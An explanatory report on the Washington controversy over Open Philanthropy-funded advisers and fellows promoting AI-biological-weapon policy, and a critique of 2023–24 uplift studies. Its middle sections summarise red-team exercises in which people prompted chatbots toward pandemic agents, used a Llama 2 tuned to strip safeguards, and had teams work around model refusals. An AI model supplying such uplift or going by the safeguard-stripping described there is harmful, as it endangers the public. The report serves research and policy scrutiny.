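# The Washington backlash against donor-funded work on AI and biological weapons, 2023–2024

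## The funder, its grantees and the policies they proposed

In 2023 and 2024, journalists, rival researchers and members of Congress attacked a loose network of Washington think tanks, advisers and policy fellows that got much of its money from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. The network had urged the government to treat AI-assisted biological weapons as one of the gravest dangers of AI. Critics argued that the evidence for this danger was thin and that the issue had become a priority more because of Open Philanthropy's money than because of the evidence. Members of the network answered that the risk deserved attention, that no donor told them what to conclude, and that Washington badly needed people who understood AI.

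By then, some of the network's ideas had become policy. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on their most capable AI models. RAND, a think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Effective altruism and its largest donor

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many give to causes such as malaria prevention. Others prioritize preventing global catastrophes. They reason that an event that could kill billions deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and engineered pandemics and advanced AI have long been among their top concerns.

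Until November 2022, effective altruism's most famous adherent was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that month, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. His charitable fund, which had backed work on pandemics and AI, collapsed with the company, but the damage to the movement's reputation lasted longer. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation for Politico, Bordelon (2023) introduced effective altruism to readers as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

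Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who later ran the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Bordelon put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion. Besides AI and biosecurity, the organisation funds global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare. It groups AI and biosecurity under global catastrophic risks but runs them as separate programmes, each with its own staff recommending grants. The sums below therefore depend on whether a count includes both programmes or only one.

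### The grants

The earliest large grant discussed here had no stated connection with AI. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $16 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank that works on epidemics and biological attacks. It was the funder's largest biosecurity grant to that date. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that its staff thought hardly anyone in biosecurity was working specifically on global catastrophes, and that the center's dependence on government contracts limited its independence. They expected the grant to raise the center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million and to pay for more communications and advocacy.

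In the same document, Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about steering the center's work. The money was mostly unrestricted, but Open Philanthropy noted that the center gave global catastrophes a lower priority than it did, recorded a plan for about a third of the center's funding and staff time to go to them, and said it would "work collaboratively to identify priority projects". This shows that the funder had a preference about subject matter and a means of pressing it, which is still far from dictating findings. Bordelon described much the same pattern to Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, saying that the funding came with few conditions beyond the area the funder would like people to focus on.

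Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) records a further grant of $20,192,755 to the center over three years. Open Philanthropy later added $10 million, in March 2023 according to Longterm Wiki, an aggregator of grant records. Together with the first grant, these come to about $46.2 million.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology think tank, received more. It was founded in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former intelligence research official who later served in the Biden White House and now runs RAND. Its two big grants total $97 million, a figure that the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) also gives. Politico and the Examiner both describe CSET as almost wholly dependent on this one donor. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the center kept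 full discretion over its research and recommendations.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped recruit CSET's staff, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he kept meeting technical people with no route into policy. Open Philanthropy incubated his fellowship and paid for its first class. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, look for a willing host, and then work for a year or two in a government office or think tank, most of them on a base salary of $105,000. Horizon has since become a separate nonprofit with other donors as well, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. It set out to fill a real shortage of technical expertise in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors and so is not neutral, quotes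 Senator Ted Cruz as saying that on AI Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing". Cruz later became the network's chief opponent in the Senate.

RAND received its money as gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes the first on a web page titled *RAND Corporation*. Open Philanthropy describes the biosecurity gift, and its own page, also titled *RAND Corporation*, covers the October 2023 gift.

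| Date | Grantee | Sum | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million over three years | General support, health security work, and an initiative on catastrophic pandemic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Before the 2019 launch | CSET, Georgetown | $55 million | Funding ahead of the launch | Bordelon |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $20.2 million over three years | Biosecurity, catastrophic risks from pathogens, a programme for emerging leaders | Open Philanthropy |
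| 2021 | CSET, Georgetown | $42 million | Additional funding | Bordelon |
| 2022 | First Horizon cohort | Nearly $3 million | Support for the first class of fellows | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $10 million over three years | Biosecurity and reducing catastrophic pandemic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund on emerging technology and security | Good Ventures |
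| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million in Politico, $14 million on the funder's page | Biosecurity research and training of specialists | Bordelon; Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center, a research fund | Open Philanthropy |

Reported totals for RAND's 2023 money differ because people added different gifts. Bordelon's "more than $15 million", published on 13 October, combines the April gift of $5.5 million with the biosecurity gift of $10 million. Cruz put the total at $16 million in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. His footnote cites the grant pages for April ($5.5 million) and October ($10.5 million), so his total omits the biosecurity gift and is close to Bordelon's only by coincidence.

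The three gifts total $26 million (5.5 + 10 + 10.5). The $25 million figure that also circulates is probably an approximation of this, though no combination of the gifts gives it exactly. The real total may be higher, because Open Philanthropy lists the biosecurity gift at $14 million rather than Politico's $10 million, which would bring the sum to $30 million (5.5 + 14 + 10.5). Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. It may have added to the gift later, and it did revise the amount of its 2019 Johns Hopkins grant in July 2022, but this is a guess. These totals exclude a further $2.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2024 for nearly the same purposes as the April gift.

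Cruz described the $16 million as money for work on "potential risks from advanced AI", the name of Open Philanthropy's grant programme. Matheny used it to fund a broader range of work, including the graduate school and the research center on China. The stated purpose of the biosecurity gift does not mention AI. So none of the three RAND gifts was declared to be for work on AI-assisted biological weapons, and the grant pages do not show how much of the money went to that subject.

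### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy also had links to two of the companies that any AI rules would govern. Bordelon traced the OpenAI link to 2016, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the money supported safety work and bought no equity. Adam D'Angelo, another early Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

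The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz personally invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, once Open Philanthropy's chief executive and by 2023 its director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to live with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. The following month Open Philanthropy made its second technology gift to RAND. Muehlhauser, who had recommended the gift, and Matheny, who was to spend it, both had roles at Anthropic.

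Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz had a financial interest, and Karnofsky's household presumably did too. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns back into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he moved his stake to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million.

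This evidence does not establish the donors' motives. The Johns Hopkins grant was made in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded, which counts against the view that the biosecurity giving was a cover for Anthropic's commercial interests. The ties are still a fair reason to ask about a conflict of interest. Cruz overstated them when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" in his Senate Commerce Committee letter. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the OpenAI grant went from Open Philanthropy to the company.

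### How outside money lawfully pays people in government

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". This is right for federal agencies but appears to be wrong for Capitol Hill, because congressional offices take fellows under their own ethics rules.

The Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains how the act works. A university, a state government, a federally funded research center or an eligible nonprofit lends an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, and the agency can extend the loan by two more. Both sides sign a written agreement and negotiate the cost, and the agency may pay all of it, some or none. The lender must already have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days, which is slightly at odds with any programme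 that recruits people in order to place them elsewhere. OPM also advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share, unless it cannot afford to. On a strict reading, a nonprofit that pays the whole salary therefore implies that it is the main beneficiary.

Officials whose salaries came from outside institutions were not always paid with donor money. When Matheny, then at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET, the university kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show.

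Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to borrowed staff. They may not take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family, a partner or "the organization with which he or she is connected" has a financial interest. For a fellow on Horizon's payroll, that organisation would be Horizon. The critics were worried about a donor who gives to Horizon and owns shares in an AI company, but the rule as OPM words it probably does not cover that donor's interests. Outsiders also have trouble finding out who is on loan, because agencies must keep records of these assignments but need not report them to OPM. Cruz complained about the lack of reporting in a July 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) to the Secretary of Commerce.

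The House Ethics Committee allows a House office to accept fellows from a mid-career education programme while their employers continue to pay them. An organisation unaffiliated with any congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. The Senate makes its own rules, so the House manual does not cover the fellows in Senate offices, on whom Bordelon concentrated. Outside funding for congressional fellows is common, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also provide it. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has asked Congress to require fellows with outside pay to disclose its source publicly.

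### The AI-bio agenda

AI-bio risk is the risk that AI systems help someone make or use a biological weapon. The network never published a single platform against it, but the same proposals kept coming up, and together they make up what one can call the AI-bio agenda:

- Developers or government testers should measure a model's "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with what they already had, such as the internet.
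- Companies should tell the government about the most capable models they are building, the results of their safety tests, and the large computing clusters they own.
- Makers of synthetic DNA and RNA should check what customers order and who those customers are, a practice known as synthesis screening.
- The government should be able to limit the release of some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
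- Companies should need a licence to build the most advanced models at all.

The proposals towards the end of the list had less support. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress, and in April 2023 his colleague Jeff Alstott privately circulated a detailed licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy did not share its worries about catastrophe.

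The proposals also need different amounts of evidence. Synthesis screening makes sense against anyone who might order dangerous material, whether or not they use a chatbot, and it costs AI companies nothing. Testing is a way to find out whether the danger exists. Limits on open-weight models and licences for new ones need more evidence, because they impose heavy costs on researchers and small firms from the first day. As measures against biological weapons, they are hard to justify unless uplift is real and large.

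## The studies of 2023 and early 2024 on AI and biological weapons

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers published five reports on whether AI gives a would-be attacker real help. Two came from a group around MIT, two from RAND and one from OpenAI. The MIT papers were alarming. The final results from RAND and OpenAI were much less so, largely because they compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. All five reports concern models from 2023, which are now several generations old and far weaker than those tested in 2025 and 2026. The results therefore help readers judge whether the policy case was sound at the time, but not how dangerous current systems are.

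### The MIT classroom and the hackathon

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues described an exercise from an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens, outlined how to obtain them, and suggested where someone without laboratory skills could get help. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory experience.

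The paper concludes a lot from a one-hour classroom exercise. The fullest critique of the exercise is *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay that a writer using the name 1a3orn posted that autumn on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. According to 1a3orn, all three groups of students had chatbots, and nobody tried the same task with a search engine. 1a3orn also noted that two of the paper's authors worked for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that had received about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. This does not show that Open Philanthropy commissioned the exercise.

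An overlapping group ran a hackathon in the autumn, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). Participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, used two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. One was the ordinary release, and the other was a "Spicy" version the researchers had tuned to remove its safeguards. Participants had to find out how to obtain a particular pandemic virus while making their bad intentions obvious. They found several of the necessary steps, but not all. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

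Neither design could measure uplift, the difference between how people perform with a model and without it, because each study measured only one of the two. Suppose eight students in ten reach a dangerous answer with a chatbot. If eight in ten also reach it with a search engine, the chatbot has added nothing, but if only two do, it has added a great deal. Distinguishing these cases requires a control group that does the same task without the model. Researchers also have to assign people to the groups at random so that the more able ones do not all end up in one group.

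The hackathon compared a safeguarded model with an unsafeguarded one, which can show what the safeguards hold back but not whether that information is hard to find elsewhere. Gopal and colleagues also let participants search the web as they went, and they scored the chat logs against a checklist compiled from online resources and published papers, so everything on the checklist was available without a language model, at least to experts.

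### RAND's red-team study

RAND published its study in two parts. The first report, in October 2023, set out the method, and leaders of the House Science Committee cited it in a letter that December. The second, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out in January 2024 and gave the results of an exercise with 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

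The researchers worked in teams of three and played attackers, a method known as red-teaming. The main part of the experiment used twelve teams spread over four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, which RAND called LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND did not name the models, both of which were available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that scores well on one and badly on the other.

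Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Most teams with LLM A complained that it refused to answer, and some with LLM B said that checking its answers used up the time it saved.

RAND ran three extra teams, all with access to models. Two were made up of people who knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored highest. The chat logs showed that its result came from diligent reading of published research and hardly at all from the model. This team also started late, so only four experts scored its plan, and it skipped a review stage that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point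 on average. The makeup of a team seems to have mattered more than access to a model.

RAND says the study was funded by "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" but doesn't name the donors. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money for biosecurity research in 2023, and some of it may have paid for this study, but that is an inference. If it did, the donor most identified with the danger helped pay for the first controlled test of it, which had a negative result.

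### What twelve teams can rule out

"No statistically significant difference" is easily misread as "no difference". The twelve scores show why that is a mistake.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22. Scores vary widely within each group, with a variance of about 0.34 for the internet-only teams and 0.99 for the others. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far luck alone would typically move it, is √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8), or about 0.46 points. For samples this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly −1.2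 to +0.8.

Any true average effect inside that range is compatible with the data at the usual standard, so RAND could not have distinguished a full-point decline in plan quality, or a half-point improvement, from no effect. The interval does exclude a large average benefit. Even an improvement of 0.8 would have raised the typical plan only from 3.5 to 4.3, and a 4 on RAND's scale is a plan with multiple flaws that needs additional effort. The study is therefore decent evidence that these two models did not turn poor planners into competent ones, but weak evidence against a modest benefit. An average over eight teams is also little help in judging whether a model might occasionally help one unusual team a lot.

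Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this. They wrote that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0, that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Even the larger sample looks too small, because it would shrink the standard error to about 0.14, and a difference of 0.22 would then be only one and a half standard errors from zero, short of significance. Their main finding, that planning an attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could help with, is stronger than the scores support. It relies on the chat logs, in which they found nothing that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet.

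Mouton and colleagues also did not test models without guardrails, which were what worried people about open weights. The hackathon used an unguarded model but, unlike the RAND study, had no control group.

### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, described a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The company randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned to GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Gryphon Scientific designed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI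 had an obvious interest in the result because it was testing its own product, though it also published its data.

Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, but that result depends on the method. OpenAI compared the groups on many tasks and measures, so some differences were likely to look significant by chance, and it applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold for each comparison. It noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. The correction is good practice because researchers could otherwise find a striking result by picking the measure afterwards, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss. OpenAI itself argued that in a test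 meant to give early warning, missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

OpenAI's own description of the result, "at most a mild uplift", is fair. The title of a forum post that shared the trial, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, is too strong. The larger gain was among people with doctorates, whereas the concern in the MIT papers was about novices. But the students used the public version of GPT-4 and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals, so the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of safeguards.

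### Search engines and laboratory skill

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known objection. She told Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), that anyone who looked into the research for a minute would see that "all of this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online". She was referring to a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding. Politico did not name the study, but the description best fits the MIT classroom exercise.

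The objection succeeds against that exercise. The researchers claimed that chatbots would widen access but did not check what the students could have reached without them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), from the same month, took the danger seriously but called it an "open question" whether current models taught such material any better than search engines did. RAND's logs later supported Raji's point for the two models it tested. Mouton and colleagues cited her remark in a note, beside a team's complaint that LLM A would not discuss things that were "all public online".

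Her objection is weaker than it seems, though, because a public fact can still take a beginner weeks to find and understand. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this point, arguing that people use language models for things they could look up because a model simplifies the information and puts it in one place. That is plausible, and OpenAI tested it with GPT-4. Participants with the model were no faster than those without it and did not find the tasks any easier, though their answers were somewhat more accurate. In early 2024, then, the convenience argument had little supporting data, most of it from experts using a model that the public could not get.

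Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argued more broadly to Politico that data on catastrophes is scarce because they have not happened yet, and that this does not make the concern unfounded. He is right about catastrophes, but uplift can be measured without one, as RAND and OpenAI showed within about a month of the article.

A separate objection is that a lack of information may not be what stops people. 1a3orn compared the case to nuclear weapons, where the obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. If knowledge is a tiny part of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplies all of it barely changes the risk. Experienced biologists often say something similar. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, likens laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly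 under someone who knows how. In its own trial, OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, but noted that bioterrorism is rare. It inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck.

This objection applies to all the studies, even the careful ones. RAND scored written plans, OpenAI scored written answers, and nobody did any laboratory work. A positive result from either would not have shown whether better plans lead to working weapons. One of the hackathon's authors replied beneath 1a3orn's essay that a model could also supply some of the missing skill. Newcomers can increasingly ask a model the questions they would ask a senior colleague in the laboratory, such as how to check whether a step has worked. Neither side had experimental evidence for its position.

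### "Propaganda or Science" and the replies

*Propaganda or Science* mainly attacked how policy papers used this research. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Some citations were background. Others led to statements by Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models and judged that the added danger was probably small but could become serious within two or three years. Anthropic had not released the data. The rest led to Sandbrink's paper, which reported no experiment and hedged its claims, and to the MIT classroom exercise, which the Centre's paper cited twice. Outside Anthropic, there was only one uncontrolled experiment, but the citations would have led a reader to think that a body of evidence existed.

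The essay was correct about the state of the evidence, and several people who disagreed with its tone said so in the comments. The hackathon author agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The author also conceded that the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

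The main reply was that the argument had always concerned future models. Commenters pointed to a footnote in the Centre's paper disclaiming any view that existing models were already too risky, and to recommendations that called for assessing models before release but not for banning those already released. One commenter asked why models, if they became good enough to speed up cancer research, would not also speed up weapons research. The hackathon author asked whether anyone would bet that language models would have no effect on biology over the next three to ten years.

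This argument is reasonable, and a null result from a dozen small teams using 2023 models cannot refute it. But the experiments added very little to it, because one can believe that models will improve and that better models will help with all kinds of biology without an experiment in which students question a chatbot. The hackathon author came close to saying so, explaining that the point would have been less clear to a policy audience without the exercise. The hackathon was therefore a demonstration, but people were citing such demonstrations as measurements. 1a3orn also noticed that the Centre's paper was less cautious elsewhere, calling it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. The argument from general usefulness would also apply to other technologies. 1a3orn's essay suggested that if web search had arrived only in 2020,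 someone could have written nearly the same paper about Google.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy paid for the work, argued that people in biosecurity often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so the public case will look weaker than the one that persuaded them. 1a3orn accepted this, but answered that anyone who asks for laws based on secret information must make sure the reasoning they do show is beyond reproach. That seems right, and the two MIT papers did not meet this standard, because both drew sweeping conclusions from designs that could hardly have produced the opposite result.

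The essay's most serious charge was against the donor, Open Philanthropy. 1a3orn suggested that it had either sincerely funded research that happened to leave out control groups, or "got what they paid for", meaning citations to support a policy it already favoured. The second explanation fits the record poorly. One commenter linked to research funded by Open Philanthropy which argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that controlling access to it would not help much. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and that the essay itself had cited a researcher there who doubted the importance of knowledge. A third, who had spent a year and a half at an organisation Open Philanthropy funded, could recall it initiating only one project. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*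 on the Effective Altruism Forum gave as a reason that they had shared the earlier, alarming claims in the movement's newsletter and ought to publicise the negative result too.

The network could still have been biased. A funder can pay for work on both sides, but only the alarming studies may reach Congress if the people who write policy papers leave out the sceptical ones. 1a3orn had searched LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Future of Humanity Institute's website for mentions of the institute's sceptical paper, and found none.

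## Press investigations of funded fellows and the dissent of biosecurity researchers

Members of Congress mostly rely on their staff to read studies like these and tell them which ones matter. On 13 October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for some of that staff. The article, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was mainly about policy fellows. In late December, Politico published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which biosecurity researchers complained about what the same money was doing to their field. Both articles mix solid reporting with a good deal of inference.

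### What Politico documented and what it inferred

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow in his office. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing with Josh Hawley to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Bordelon also found current or former fellows on the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. Some of the fellows, including Young's, worked on biosecurity.

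Horizon listed its fellows openly on its website, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy had published the names, biographies and host offices of the first class. Of those 15 people, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress, one in Heinrich's office and one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Two of the biosecurity fellows joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which already depended heavily on the same donor. Another went to the Department of Health and Human Services. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow, presumably the same person, had helped run the department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks.

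Other outlets exaggerated the story. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". One of Bordelon's sources had called the influence "hidden", but a public staff page makes "covertly" hard to justify.

The first of Bordelon's two inferences from these facts was that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was photographs of two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September, and a web page on which Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's duties. Open Philanthropy wrote that page in 2021, before it had placed anyone, and the list describes in general terms what congressional aides do, including research, preparing hearings and building coalitions.

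The inference is probably still right, because fellows from other programmes did similar work. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who spent 2023–24 in Senator Mark Kelly's office on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), listed technical analysis of proposed AI legislation first among her duties. But fellows could help to write a bill without steering it, and Bordelon did not identify a provision in any bill that a fellow had written or changed to suit Open Philanthropy.

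Bordelon also inferred that all this served AI companies, which took more steps to show than his first inference. Moskovitz held shares in Anthropic and financed Open Philanthropy, which financed Horizon, which paid a fellow who advised a senator. The senator might then write a rule, and that rule might help Anthropic. Bordelon established the early links well, but for the last two he had only critics' opinions.

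### How the fellowship chose its people

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither group screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon had found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the programme was open to people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-run effects of technology. It also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023, the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

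Open Philanthropy had been blunter a year earlier, when it was recruiting the first class on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021) listed three selection criteria besides seniority, the first of which was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally.) In a question session on the same forum, *AMA* (2021), someone asked how the programme would differ from TechCongress and AAAS, the established fellowships for technical people. The organisers answered that the experience would be much the same, but that they were "particularly excited" about applicants who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

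So the programme did begin by selecting fellows for their interest in the donor's priorities. The spokespeople were talking about the present, and Horizon may well have dropped the criterion when it became a separate organisation. Someone can also be interested in the long-term effects of AI without believing that AI will kill everyone. But anyone who took the denial to describe how the first fellows were chosen would have been misled.

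The resulting class was more mixed than the criterion suggests. One junior fellow had done doctoral research on algorithmic fairness and went to work on equity in civic technology. Another had organised for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023 on the civil rights harms of existing AI. Others had the backgrounds a critic would expect, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

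Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, also told Politico that even before Horizon existed as a legal entity, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start. Documents from 2021 suggest a closer relationship. In the question session, the organisers referred to "the project team that is helping OP run the fellowship", and named Luke Muehlhauser, who by 2023 sat on Anthropic's board, as its programme officer. Open Philanthropy said on the application page that it would have to agree to any extension of a fellowship, along with the fellow and the host. Levine's statement may be literally true, since a programme officer can leave the selection of fellows to contractors, but Open Philanthropy was less separate from the fellowship at the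 beginning than he made it sound.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Stretton thought Horizon did not meet this standard because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

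That description is too strong, because Open Philanthropy was a donor with links to the industry and most of the fellows it funded had never worked for an AI company. Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it included people with varied views on existential danger, and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from any donor who seems to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship, and that people who have worked at big AI companies are sometimes those companies' harshest critics. Levine said it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were after money.

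Stretton's rule covers policy interests as well as financial ones, and the charge is much more convincing on policy. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting to influence the government. In the 2021 question session, the organisers said they had based the fellowship in the United States because its government was "especially important to our programmatic priorities", and that much of the value would come from moving people into government careers. A donor with this aim can fund people who already share its concerns to work where decisions are made, without needing to give them instructions. The Washington Examiner, which has been hostile to the network, conceded in 2026 that donors often back people who already agree with them, but added that some people think this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy. That seems a fair description of the early fellowship, and it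 doesn't imply that anyone was corrupt.

Stretton's rule is too broad. Applied strictly, it would end most fellowships that concentrate on a single subject, because few foundations pay for a specialist in Congress without caring about the specialty. The offices that host these fellows have few other sources of expertise.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the donor, and asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a foundation supposedly at arm's length. Published biographies address part of this complaint, but Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since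 the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

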